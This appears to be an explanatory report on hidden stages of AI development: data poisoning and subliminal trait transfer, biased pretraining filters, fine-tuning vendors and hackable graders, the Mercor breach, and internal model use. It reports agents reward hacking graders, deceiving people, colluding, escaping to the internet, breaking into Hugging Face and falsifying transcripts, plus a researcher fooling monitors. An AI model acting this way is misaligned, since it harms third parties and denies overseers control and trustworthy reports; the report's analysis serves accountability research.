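Ordinary output testing would probably miss this fault, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase. A filter for harmful content may miss it too, since a poisoned page need not discuss anything dangerous. However, the planted behaviour was harmless and simple. The experiment does not show that the same number would be enough for subtler behaviours or for the largest commercial models, or that the effect would survive all the later training a chatbot receives.

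*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, in which a model picks up a trait from filtered data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Software removed any output that contained anything else. When they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on these lists, the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 12% to more than 60%. In another version, the teacher gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave some malicious answers.

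A word list could not have caught these traits, because the data contained no words. The researchers also failed to detect them with classifiers or by showing the data to another model. The traits seem to be in statistical patterns that influence only a similar model. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

That condition matters because developers now train models partly on the output of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. It also describes GPT-6 Astra as a new model rather than a modification of an older one, which probably makes this kind of transfer less likely. An outsider would need to know how closely the models are related to be sure. Reading the synthetic data would not settle the question, so a record of where the data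 came from is more useful for checking for this fault.

### What filters wrongly remove

Audits of real filters suggest that the harmless documents they remove are not a random sample of the web. If they were, losing the 20 million in the worked example would do limited damage.

The builders of the C4 dataset deleted every page containing a word from a list that Shutterstock, the stock-photo company, had made to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues audited the dataset in 2021 and estimated that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in White American English. The list had also removed harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people, because some of its words can describe either a person or pornography.

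Five years later, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same list, another word list and two classifiers on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. They compared the results for sentences that mention different groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men.

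These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't mean that the list flags three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. The useful comparison is between groups, and even that depends on the filter. The other word list, which concentrates on racist and misogynist slurs, flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than other sentences.

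Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, including a sentence about how to examine a wart. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the overall error rate. The students also disagreed on 15% of their decisions. Still, if readers would keep so much of the text a filter discards, its developer has reason to look at samples before trusting it.

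The filters also missed text they were meant to catch. A separate moderation model flagged 2,948 sentences as toxic or demeaning after all four filters had passed them. That count is only as reliable as the moderation model, and the students would also have kept most of what the moderation models flagged.

The Shutterstock list drew public criticism in 2021 but was still common enough in 2026 to be worth auditing again. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish, with every filter, how often it flags text about different groups. None of the four filters they tested was a commercial developer's private filter, so their results don't show whether such filters are better or worse.

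### What leading developers say about their filters

OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, which follows a template under EU law, lists deduplication, quality filtering, safety filtering and the removal of personal information. It also lists keyword rules, fingerprint matching and classifiers as measures OpenAI "may" use against illegal content. It doesn't give the filters' thresholds or error rates, or the amount of data they removed. Some of its sentences also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, so readers can't tell whether the company changed its filters between the two models.

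Anthropic and Google are no more precise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for a model released in June 2026, mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's November model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and headed the corresponding part "The Usual Model Training Summary". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material among the material the company filters, on a "case-by-case basis". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a later model, refers readers to the previous version's card.

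O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that no leading developer said precisely what and how much it filtered, how it did so, or how it judged success. Chen and colleagues' study is a partial exception, since Anthropic published the methods, the threshold and the test results. But they were reporting an experiment, and they didn't say how many documents were removed or which filter, if any, Anthropic applies to the models it sells.

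There appears to be no public account of an outsider inspecting a leading commercial developer's pretraining filter. The outside work that developers report concerns finished models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on independent testing for weapons-related risks, cyberattacks and manipulation. Outsiders have also graded some developers' training disclosures. *Gemma 4*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave Google's training summary for that model a C, mostly because it gave general descriptions where the template calls for detail.

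In April 2026, OpenAI released a model that finds and redacts personal information (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). Anyone can now measure the model's mistakes on their own text, but to learn how OpenAI's training data were filtered, they would also need to know which version the company ran, at what threshold and on which documents.

Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, blames both cost and secrecy. She told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that academic and non-profit groups can seldom afford such experiments, while companies that can afford them keep the details secret because of competition and fear of copyright claims. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but also withheld something,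 the text they had filtered out, as a precaution against misuse. That is a good reason to keep the text from the public, but a company could still publish a count of what it removed or show a sample to an auditor in confidence.

Google's *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3* (2024), an internal draft that became a court exhibit in the US government's antitrust case over web search, estimates that filtering had removed about half of 160 billion tokens in one part of the company's web data. The draft attributes this to "GE", presumably Google-Extended, the setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini's training. The filter enforced publishers' wishes and was not a safety measure, and the figure was only a staff estimate. But Google's model cards leave out figures of this kind, and this one became public through the lawsuit.

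## Outside vendors of fine-tuning data

Pretraining mostly uses existing text, but fine-tuning often needs new material, such as a tax lawyer's answer to a tricky question, and a way to grade the model's own answers. Developers buy much of this from vendors, usually under contracts that keep the customer's identity, the instructions and the workers' names confidential.

### What vendors sell

Vendors sell four main products. A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. A rating records which of two answers a worker prefers, or how good one answer is. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives points for each item, so that software can mark work that has no single right answer. A task environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop, with a job for the model to do and a program, called a grader, that checks whether the model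 did it.

Demand has moved from ratings towards rubrics and environments. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, explains why. Chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. They improved faster at programming, because software can check whether a program runs and the model can learn by trial and error. Developers have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write comparable tests for finance, advertising and other work.

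Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a recruitment site in 2023, shows how fast this market has grown. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which relays a report on a leaked financial document. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs task environments. Mercor's customers include three direct competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

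Workers often deal with a platform whose name differs from the vendor's. Scale AI, an older vendor, has used a platform called Remotasks, and its rival Surge AI uses one called Data Annotation Tech, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry. Separate recruiters may advertise the jobs. Someone who trains a famous chatbot can therefore go through a recruiter, a platform and a vendor without learning which company will use the work.

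### One task, from order to reward

Suppose a developer wants its model to write better advertising copy. Its researchers specify the kinds of request they need, the faults they want to correct and the number of examples. Managers at the vendor turn this specification into instructions for workers. If the instructions leave out the reason for a rule, workers will have to guess how to apply it to cases it doesn't mention.

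凤凰网 describes one such worker, a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya. A recruiter called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and the link led to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor then added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. Managers called the developer "the client" and never told her what the project was for.

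Katya had to invent a request, write an ideal answer to it, and write a detailed rubric listing what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Other workers then reviewed the results. When a reviewer changes a rubric, the change is useful evidence of where two careful people disagreed. If the vendor delivers only the final version, the developer can't distinguish a rubric that everyone accepted from one that workers disagreed about.

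During reinforcement learning, another model would score each answer to Katya's request against her rubric and add up the points to set the reward, reducing hours of her judgement to one number per answer. To trace a bad habit in the trained model back to her rubric, the developer would need to know which rubric produced which rewards, which version of the instructions she followed, and what the reviewer changed.

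Some of those records may not last. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, without warning. A researcher who finds a puzzling rubric months later may have nobody to ask, and the vendor may be the only company with the Slack discussion where workers settled doubtful cases. Workers can also pass jobs to other people, much as clothing factories subcontract orders without the brand's permission. Vendors presumably use identity checks and monitoring software partly to prevent this.

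### A grader that accepts wrong answers

A bad automatic grader can give full marks to work that fails completely, whereas a bad rubric item distorts only part of a score. Suppose a vendor's task asks the model to write a refund program for a hotel. Guests get all their money back if they cancel at least 14 days ahead, half if they cancel 7 to 13 days ahead, and nothing after that. The grader runs the program on three bookings, but by an oversight all three guests cancelled at least 14 days ahead, so a program that refunds everybody in full will pass.

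In 90 of 100 attempts, the model tries to apply the rules. It succeeds in 54 of these, and the other 36 programs crash. In the remaining ten attempts, it refunds everybody.

| Approach | Attempts | Passed | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rules | 90 | 54 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Refund everybody | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All attempts | 100 | 64 | 54 | 0.64 |

Common forms of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's score with the average. A program that refunds everybody scores 0.36 above that average, while attempts to apply the rules average 0.04 below it, so training makes the useless program more common. If the model refunds everybody in 20 of its next 100 attempts and gets no better at applying the rules, 68 attempts will pass but only 48 will be correct. The developer will see the pass rate rise while the model gets worse. The model might learn to apply the rules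 reliably before it comes to rely on the shortcut, but even then a correct program and one that refunds everybody would earn the same reward.

Random grading mistakes do less damage. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result, based on a simplified model of training, that training still teaches the right behaviour if the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Systematic errors like the hotel grader's can make training stall or collapse. In one experiment the paper cites, making half of the graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by seven points.

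*Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, documents a similar fault in a real training run. Its grader used a language model to judge part of each task. During training, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judging model and made it accept wrong work. The researchers stopped this by adding a style check.

Audits published in 2026 show that weak graders are common, though the rate varies widely. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three leading models to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the graders' code, but they passed 409 of the tasks (22%) by cheating. Another model judged which passes were cheats, and the researchers found no false positives in the 49 environments they checked by hand.

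*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a similar search for programs that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct solution. It found such programs for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in a collection called SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Wrong passes were much rarer when nobody was deliberately attacking the grader, with 12 found in a review of 1,344 results on DeepSWE's public leaderboard. The higher rates matter more for training, because a model makes many attempts and the training software reinforces any loophole the model finds.

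Graders also reject good work, and some tasks are impossible. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites an audit of 150 sampled failures in which 15.3% had been wrongly marked as failures. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the tasks in a set of unchecked, machine-made web environments had wrongly passed as feasible. A more careful checking process cut this to 2.3%, so vendors and developers could prevent many of these faults.

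All these audits used either public collections or environments that researchers had built themselves. No comparable figure appears to exist for the private environments that vendors sell. Paying customers may demand better graders than a free collection offers, but outsiders can't check private environments for loopholes.

Vendors' own results are also hard to interpret, because the graders used in training and testing may share a fault. Mercor reported that training a Chinese model, Qwen3.5, on 1,928 of its tasks raised the success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. If the graders for the two sets do share a fault, some of that gain may come from exploiting it. Output testing has the same weakness when the tester reuses the vendor's grader, which would never reveal the mistake in the hotel program.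 Trying the program on a cancellation ten days ahead would reveal it immediately.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through third-party software. Attackers had first tampered with Trivy, a program that scans code for security problems. The release process for LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models, ran Trivy automatically, and the tampered copy could read the passwords that LiteLLM's staff used to publish new versions, according to the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*). On 24 March the attackers used those passwords to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. The malware reached several companies, including Mercor. An AI developer that bought data from Mercor was therefore three suppliers away from the original weakness in Trivy.

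Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, confirms that an intruder downloaded data and gives 24 to 30 March as the period of access. In a public statement on the same day in June, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers was also very limited, because many of them run the work on their own platforms. Outside security firms helped investigate, but this account of their findings is Mercor's own.

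The larger claims come from the extortion gang Lapsus$, which announced on 30 March that it had stolen about four terabytes of data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, describes samples on the gang's website that appeared to include Slack data, internal tickets, and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Based on the hackers' claims and court filings, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Mercor had not confirmed the total, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

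Even if that breakdown is accurate, it has no separate entry for training data. Kannegieter acknowledges in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that outsiders don't know how much annotated data or information about developers' methods the gang took. The gang was allegedly selling copies of the stolen files for $1 million each, less than Mercor was paying its contractors every day. A rival developer could have saved a great deal if the files contained many finished projects, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

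After the breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely and made no public comment. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, though Anthropic had not commented publicly by early April. In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. This appears to conflict with a July report that Meta had still not returned, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Mercor's revenue still grew by 70% in the first half of the year.

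Lisa Gill, a contractor in Hawaii, filed a class action on 1 April alleging that weak security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. That number is less than 1% of five million, so it is compatible with Mercor's "very limited subset". By 22 April there were at least seven class actions. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) lists recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the material allegedly exposed in the breach. One suit, in Texas, also names the company behind LiteLLM and a compliance firm called Delve, according to compliancehub.wiki.

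These cases may not make much evidence public. Mercor's contract requires private arbitration for disputes with workers, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm that represents claimants. If judges enforce that clause, the public may never learn how Mercor protected its data or whether the workers' allegations are true.

Developers had disclosed very little about any of this. The breach and the suits drew attention to how much vendors may know about their workers, and Meta's pause suggests that the company thought a vendor might hold secrets worth protecting. Mercor explained that many customers use their own platforms. The vendor may not have the instructions and ratings for those projects, so an auditor would probably have to ask the developer for them.

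The breach made Mercor, a hidden supplier, famous for several weeks, which makes it a small test of whether stages of AI development escape scrutiny because they are hard to see. More scrutiny did follow, but it concerned security and privacy, where workers had legal claims to bring. Nobody outside the industry appears to have examined Mercor's rubrics or graders as a result. Users of the finished models have a stake in both but no obvious right to see them.

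### Leaked instructions and the people who follow them

Earlier leaks revealed more about the work itself. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Strangers could also edit some of them and might have changed what Scale's workers were teaching a model, though Business Insider reported no tampering. The next month it published a list from Surge AI of websites that workers on an Anthropic project could and could not use. Anthropic said it had not known about the list. If so, Surge was deciding which sources would shape Claude's answers without telling Anthropic, which makes Claude.

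In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Sama, the outsourcing company that employed them, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour under its contracts. The labels helped OpenAI build a tool to detect such text.

Many jobs now require professional skills and pay far more. Surge paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported much higher advertised rates for some specialists. The same article mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

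Advertised rates are a poor guide to income because the work is irregular. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, which would have been roughly $409 million in the first half of 2026. It says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. That averages about $525 per person per week, or less than 12 hours' pay at Katya's starting rate. The figures come from different months and the average hides large differences, but most of these workers probably don't earn the equivalent of a full-time professional salary. None of this evidence shows whether conditions have improved for workers in poorer countries.

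Workers also get little warning and have limited privacy. Mercor's next offer to Katya gave her 45 minutes to sign a contract and join an introductory call on a Sunday evening. Scale and Surge have both been sued in California over unpaid wages and classifying workers as contractors instead of employees. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (October 2026) covered accusations that Scale had spied on the people training AI. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints under EU data protection law over online tracking, biometric checks and unanswered requests for personal data, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). These are allegations, but they point to a conflict. An auditor needs to know who did the work, and the systems that record this can intrude on workers' lives.

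Poor working conditions can also lower the quality of the data. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, who had worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, complained that vendors there supplied mislabelled data from badly paid people without relevant knowledge. Chen was promoting a more expensive competitor, but his complaint is plausible, because workers with insecure jobs have little reason to question confusing instructions.

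Vendors' workers may also see users' private information. Katya's second project involved grading real conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Mercor's managers had not named the client for her first project, and the feature does not identify the chatbot in this one. In a separate case, two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has not yet tested that claim.

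### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

Developers have a commercial reason to protect rubrics and tasks. These show which skills a company is trying to improve and how it defines good work, and a rival that obtained them could avoid much of the expense of developing its own. Companies have acted on this concern at some cost to themselves. Google planned to leave Scale after Meta bought a stake in it, because Scale's other customers feared leaks, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The same concern may explain Meta's decision to stop working with Mercor.

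The argument is weaker for environments that vendors sell more than once. According to EconoTimes, investigations by ChinaTalk and Forbes found that American vendors also supply Chinese developers, and that some adapt environments or offer standard datasets to several buyers. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba. The founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, have attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales, and Mercor's chief executive denies helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Micro1's founder has a commercial interest in the dispute. Still, a developer can hardly treat an environment as its own secret if rivals can buy it, and a faulty grader in a shared environment could affect several companies' models.

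Security is a better reason to restrict some material. An environment for training models to break into computers could be dangerous if malicious people obtained it, although ChinaTalk did not establish that the sales it investigated included any. Naming vendors could also help attackers choose targets. The Mercor breach is only limited evidence of that risk, because the attackers got in through a poisoned library that reached thousands of companies and did not need a list of OpenAI's suppliers.

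None of these reasons applies strongly to workers' pay, the number of subcontractors or the error rate of a vendor's graders, because publishing those would reveal little about how a developer trains its model. An auditor could also check the graders without making the tasks public, by signing a confidentiality agreement, taking a random sample of tasks and trying to get wrong solutions accepted. When researchers ran such a test on SWE-bench Pro V2, a sample of 100 tasks was enough to find 23 whose graders accepted a wrong solution.

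## Models used inside the company before or without release

Some models never reach customers. In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it did not intend to release and that only a small number of its staff used. People outside the company could not have signed up to test it.

### How an internal model differs from the one on sale

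Staff sometimes need to run a model without the public version's protections, such as its hidden instructions, its filters and the software that reviews its actions. Researchers learn little about how well a model can hack if a filter blocks their requests, so OpenAI ran its July tests without the usual filters.

Removing the protections can greatly change a model's behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. For example, if the bare model did this in one run out of ten, the protected version would do it in fewer than one in a thousand, and a tester who ran the protected version 100 times would probably see nothing wrong.

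Internal agents can also do damage that a customer's agent cannot, because they run on the company's research computers. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters, including access to the passwords and keys stored there.

Internal models also change constantly. Training produces a series of saved versions, and researchers fine-tune copies for different purposes, so a test of one version may not apply to the next. Even the company can lose track of which versions are running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but they later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

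Users of a public chatbot post its mistakes online, where journalists and rivals can see them. Only staff and automatic monitors are likely to detect an internal model's mistakes, and the company decides whether anyone else hears about them.

### How much work the models do

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents doing "significant engineering work" at AI companies but gives no percentage. The best recent figure is for speed at one company, Anthropic, where METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without that assistance would have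 been about 1.2 times its old level.

The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers, unlike much of a researcher's work.

Surveys of staff give similar numbers but deserve less trust. According to the forum post *wunan's Shortform*, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain in productivity and a mean above threefold. wunan did not believe these figures, partly because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

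Counting the code that models write would not show how much they speed up research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in the same proportion. Even if a model made coding instantaneous, they could finish at most twice as many projects in the same time. A reader raised this kind of limit in a discussion that METR's Thomas Kwa started about research speed at Anthropic.

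### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, an outside group, study their internal models for the first Frontier Risk Report. METR could also see the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The companies shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR assessed each company's internal use as a whole, so it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a product release.

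METR wanted to know whether internal agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use to assess what AI agents could do. The agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

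To assess motive, which is harder to measure, METR relied mainly on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

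Models' opportunity for harmful behaviour depended on the companies' safeguards. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their reasoning. Real monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring by acting as a model inside the company disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model would have to do that planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it.

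METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed that they had done so only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement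 on earlier arrangements.

METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The report is therefore more likely to understate an individual company's failings than to exaggerate them. Readers can take its general warning seriously but can't infer that every participant's safeguards were adequate.

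METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 5 December, its front page listed no second edition, but did list narrower work, including the Anthropic assessment and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. These projects each cover one company, so they can't replace a survey of four companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, OpenAI was testing how well the prototype and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit security flaws. This was strictly an evaluation rather than internal deployment, because nobody was using the agents' output for real work. But the agents ran with reduced safeguards on the company's research computers, so outsiders could see no more of this testing than of any other internal use.

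OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents given those 198 tasks seldom stopped trying. They found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, but they had misunderstood the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test lacked the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

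The table shows who knew about the agents' activity at each point.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server, repaired it and resumed testing | OpenAI's responders; the server software's maker learned of the flaw |
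| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder that week or soon after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public, but nobody had identified the model |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion. Its security software, which uses language models to sort through warnings, connected several suspicious signals. AI agents then helped its staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

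The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

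OpenAI might still have caught the agents if they had never damaged another company, because the alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. But the public would probably have heard little or nothing that July, even if OpenAI had published something later. After the server takeover in early July, OpenAI privately reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed testing. The earlier warnings became public through its later accounts of the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described them as signs that the company had missed and failed to act on.

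Another incident suggests that having a victim isn't always enough to make an incident public quickly. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. This became public in September, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026). Hugging Face had security staff who could reconstruct an attack within days and a large community that would read about it. The owner of an old wiki is less likely to have either.

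### What investigators could examine

After Hugging Face made the intrusion public, it released details faster than OpenAI did. By late July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had issued an update of seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full technical report and METR's investigation both appeared on 26 August.

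Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but any auditor who relies on a company's logs now has to consider that a model may have altered them.

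OpenAI set the dates that METR could cover. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated the incident. METR could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than it could explain why staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. It has since asked for future investigations to include access to every model involved, interviews with staff and searches of the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

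The break-in supports the visibility explanation better than the Mercor breach does. Publicity about Mercor led to lawsuits over personal data but apparently no outside inspection of the company's rubrics. Publicity about the Hugging Face break-in led outsiders to examine the agents themselves. The US Senate also held a hearing at which METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But staff need the authority to act on warnings as well as access to them. The agents' activity had been partly visible inside OpenAI since May, yet the leaders handling the July server takeover did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, even though another team had seen some of it weeks earlier.

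METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but a pre-release test would never have covered the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI was not planning to release it. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have been more useful. OpenAI already did this for most of its internal coding agents, but not for these evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the system was in use after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

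### What companies could disclose, and what they do

METR argued in 2025 that companies should publish their policies for using models internally, but should not have to share everything about the models. These policies would explain how a company decides to develop stronger models, discloses dangerous capabilities and controls the risks of internal use. METR also wanted much stronger whistleblower protection, to help assure the public that companies follow their policies.

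*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, divides information about internally used models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. A company could use the framework for public documents such as system cards, or for private reports under new rules in California, New York and the European Union.

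Anthropic's risk reports include some of this information. In the first, a pilot from summer 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

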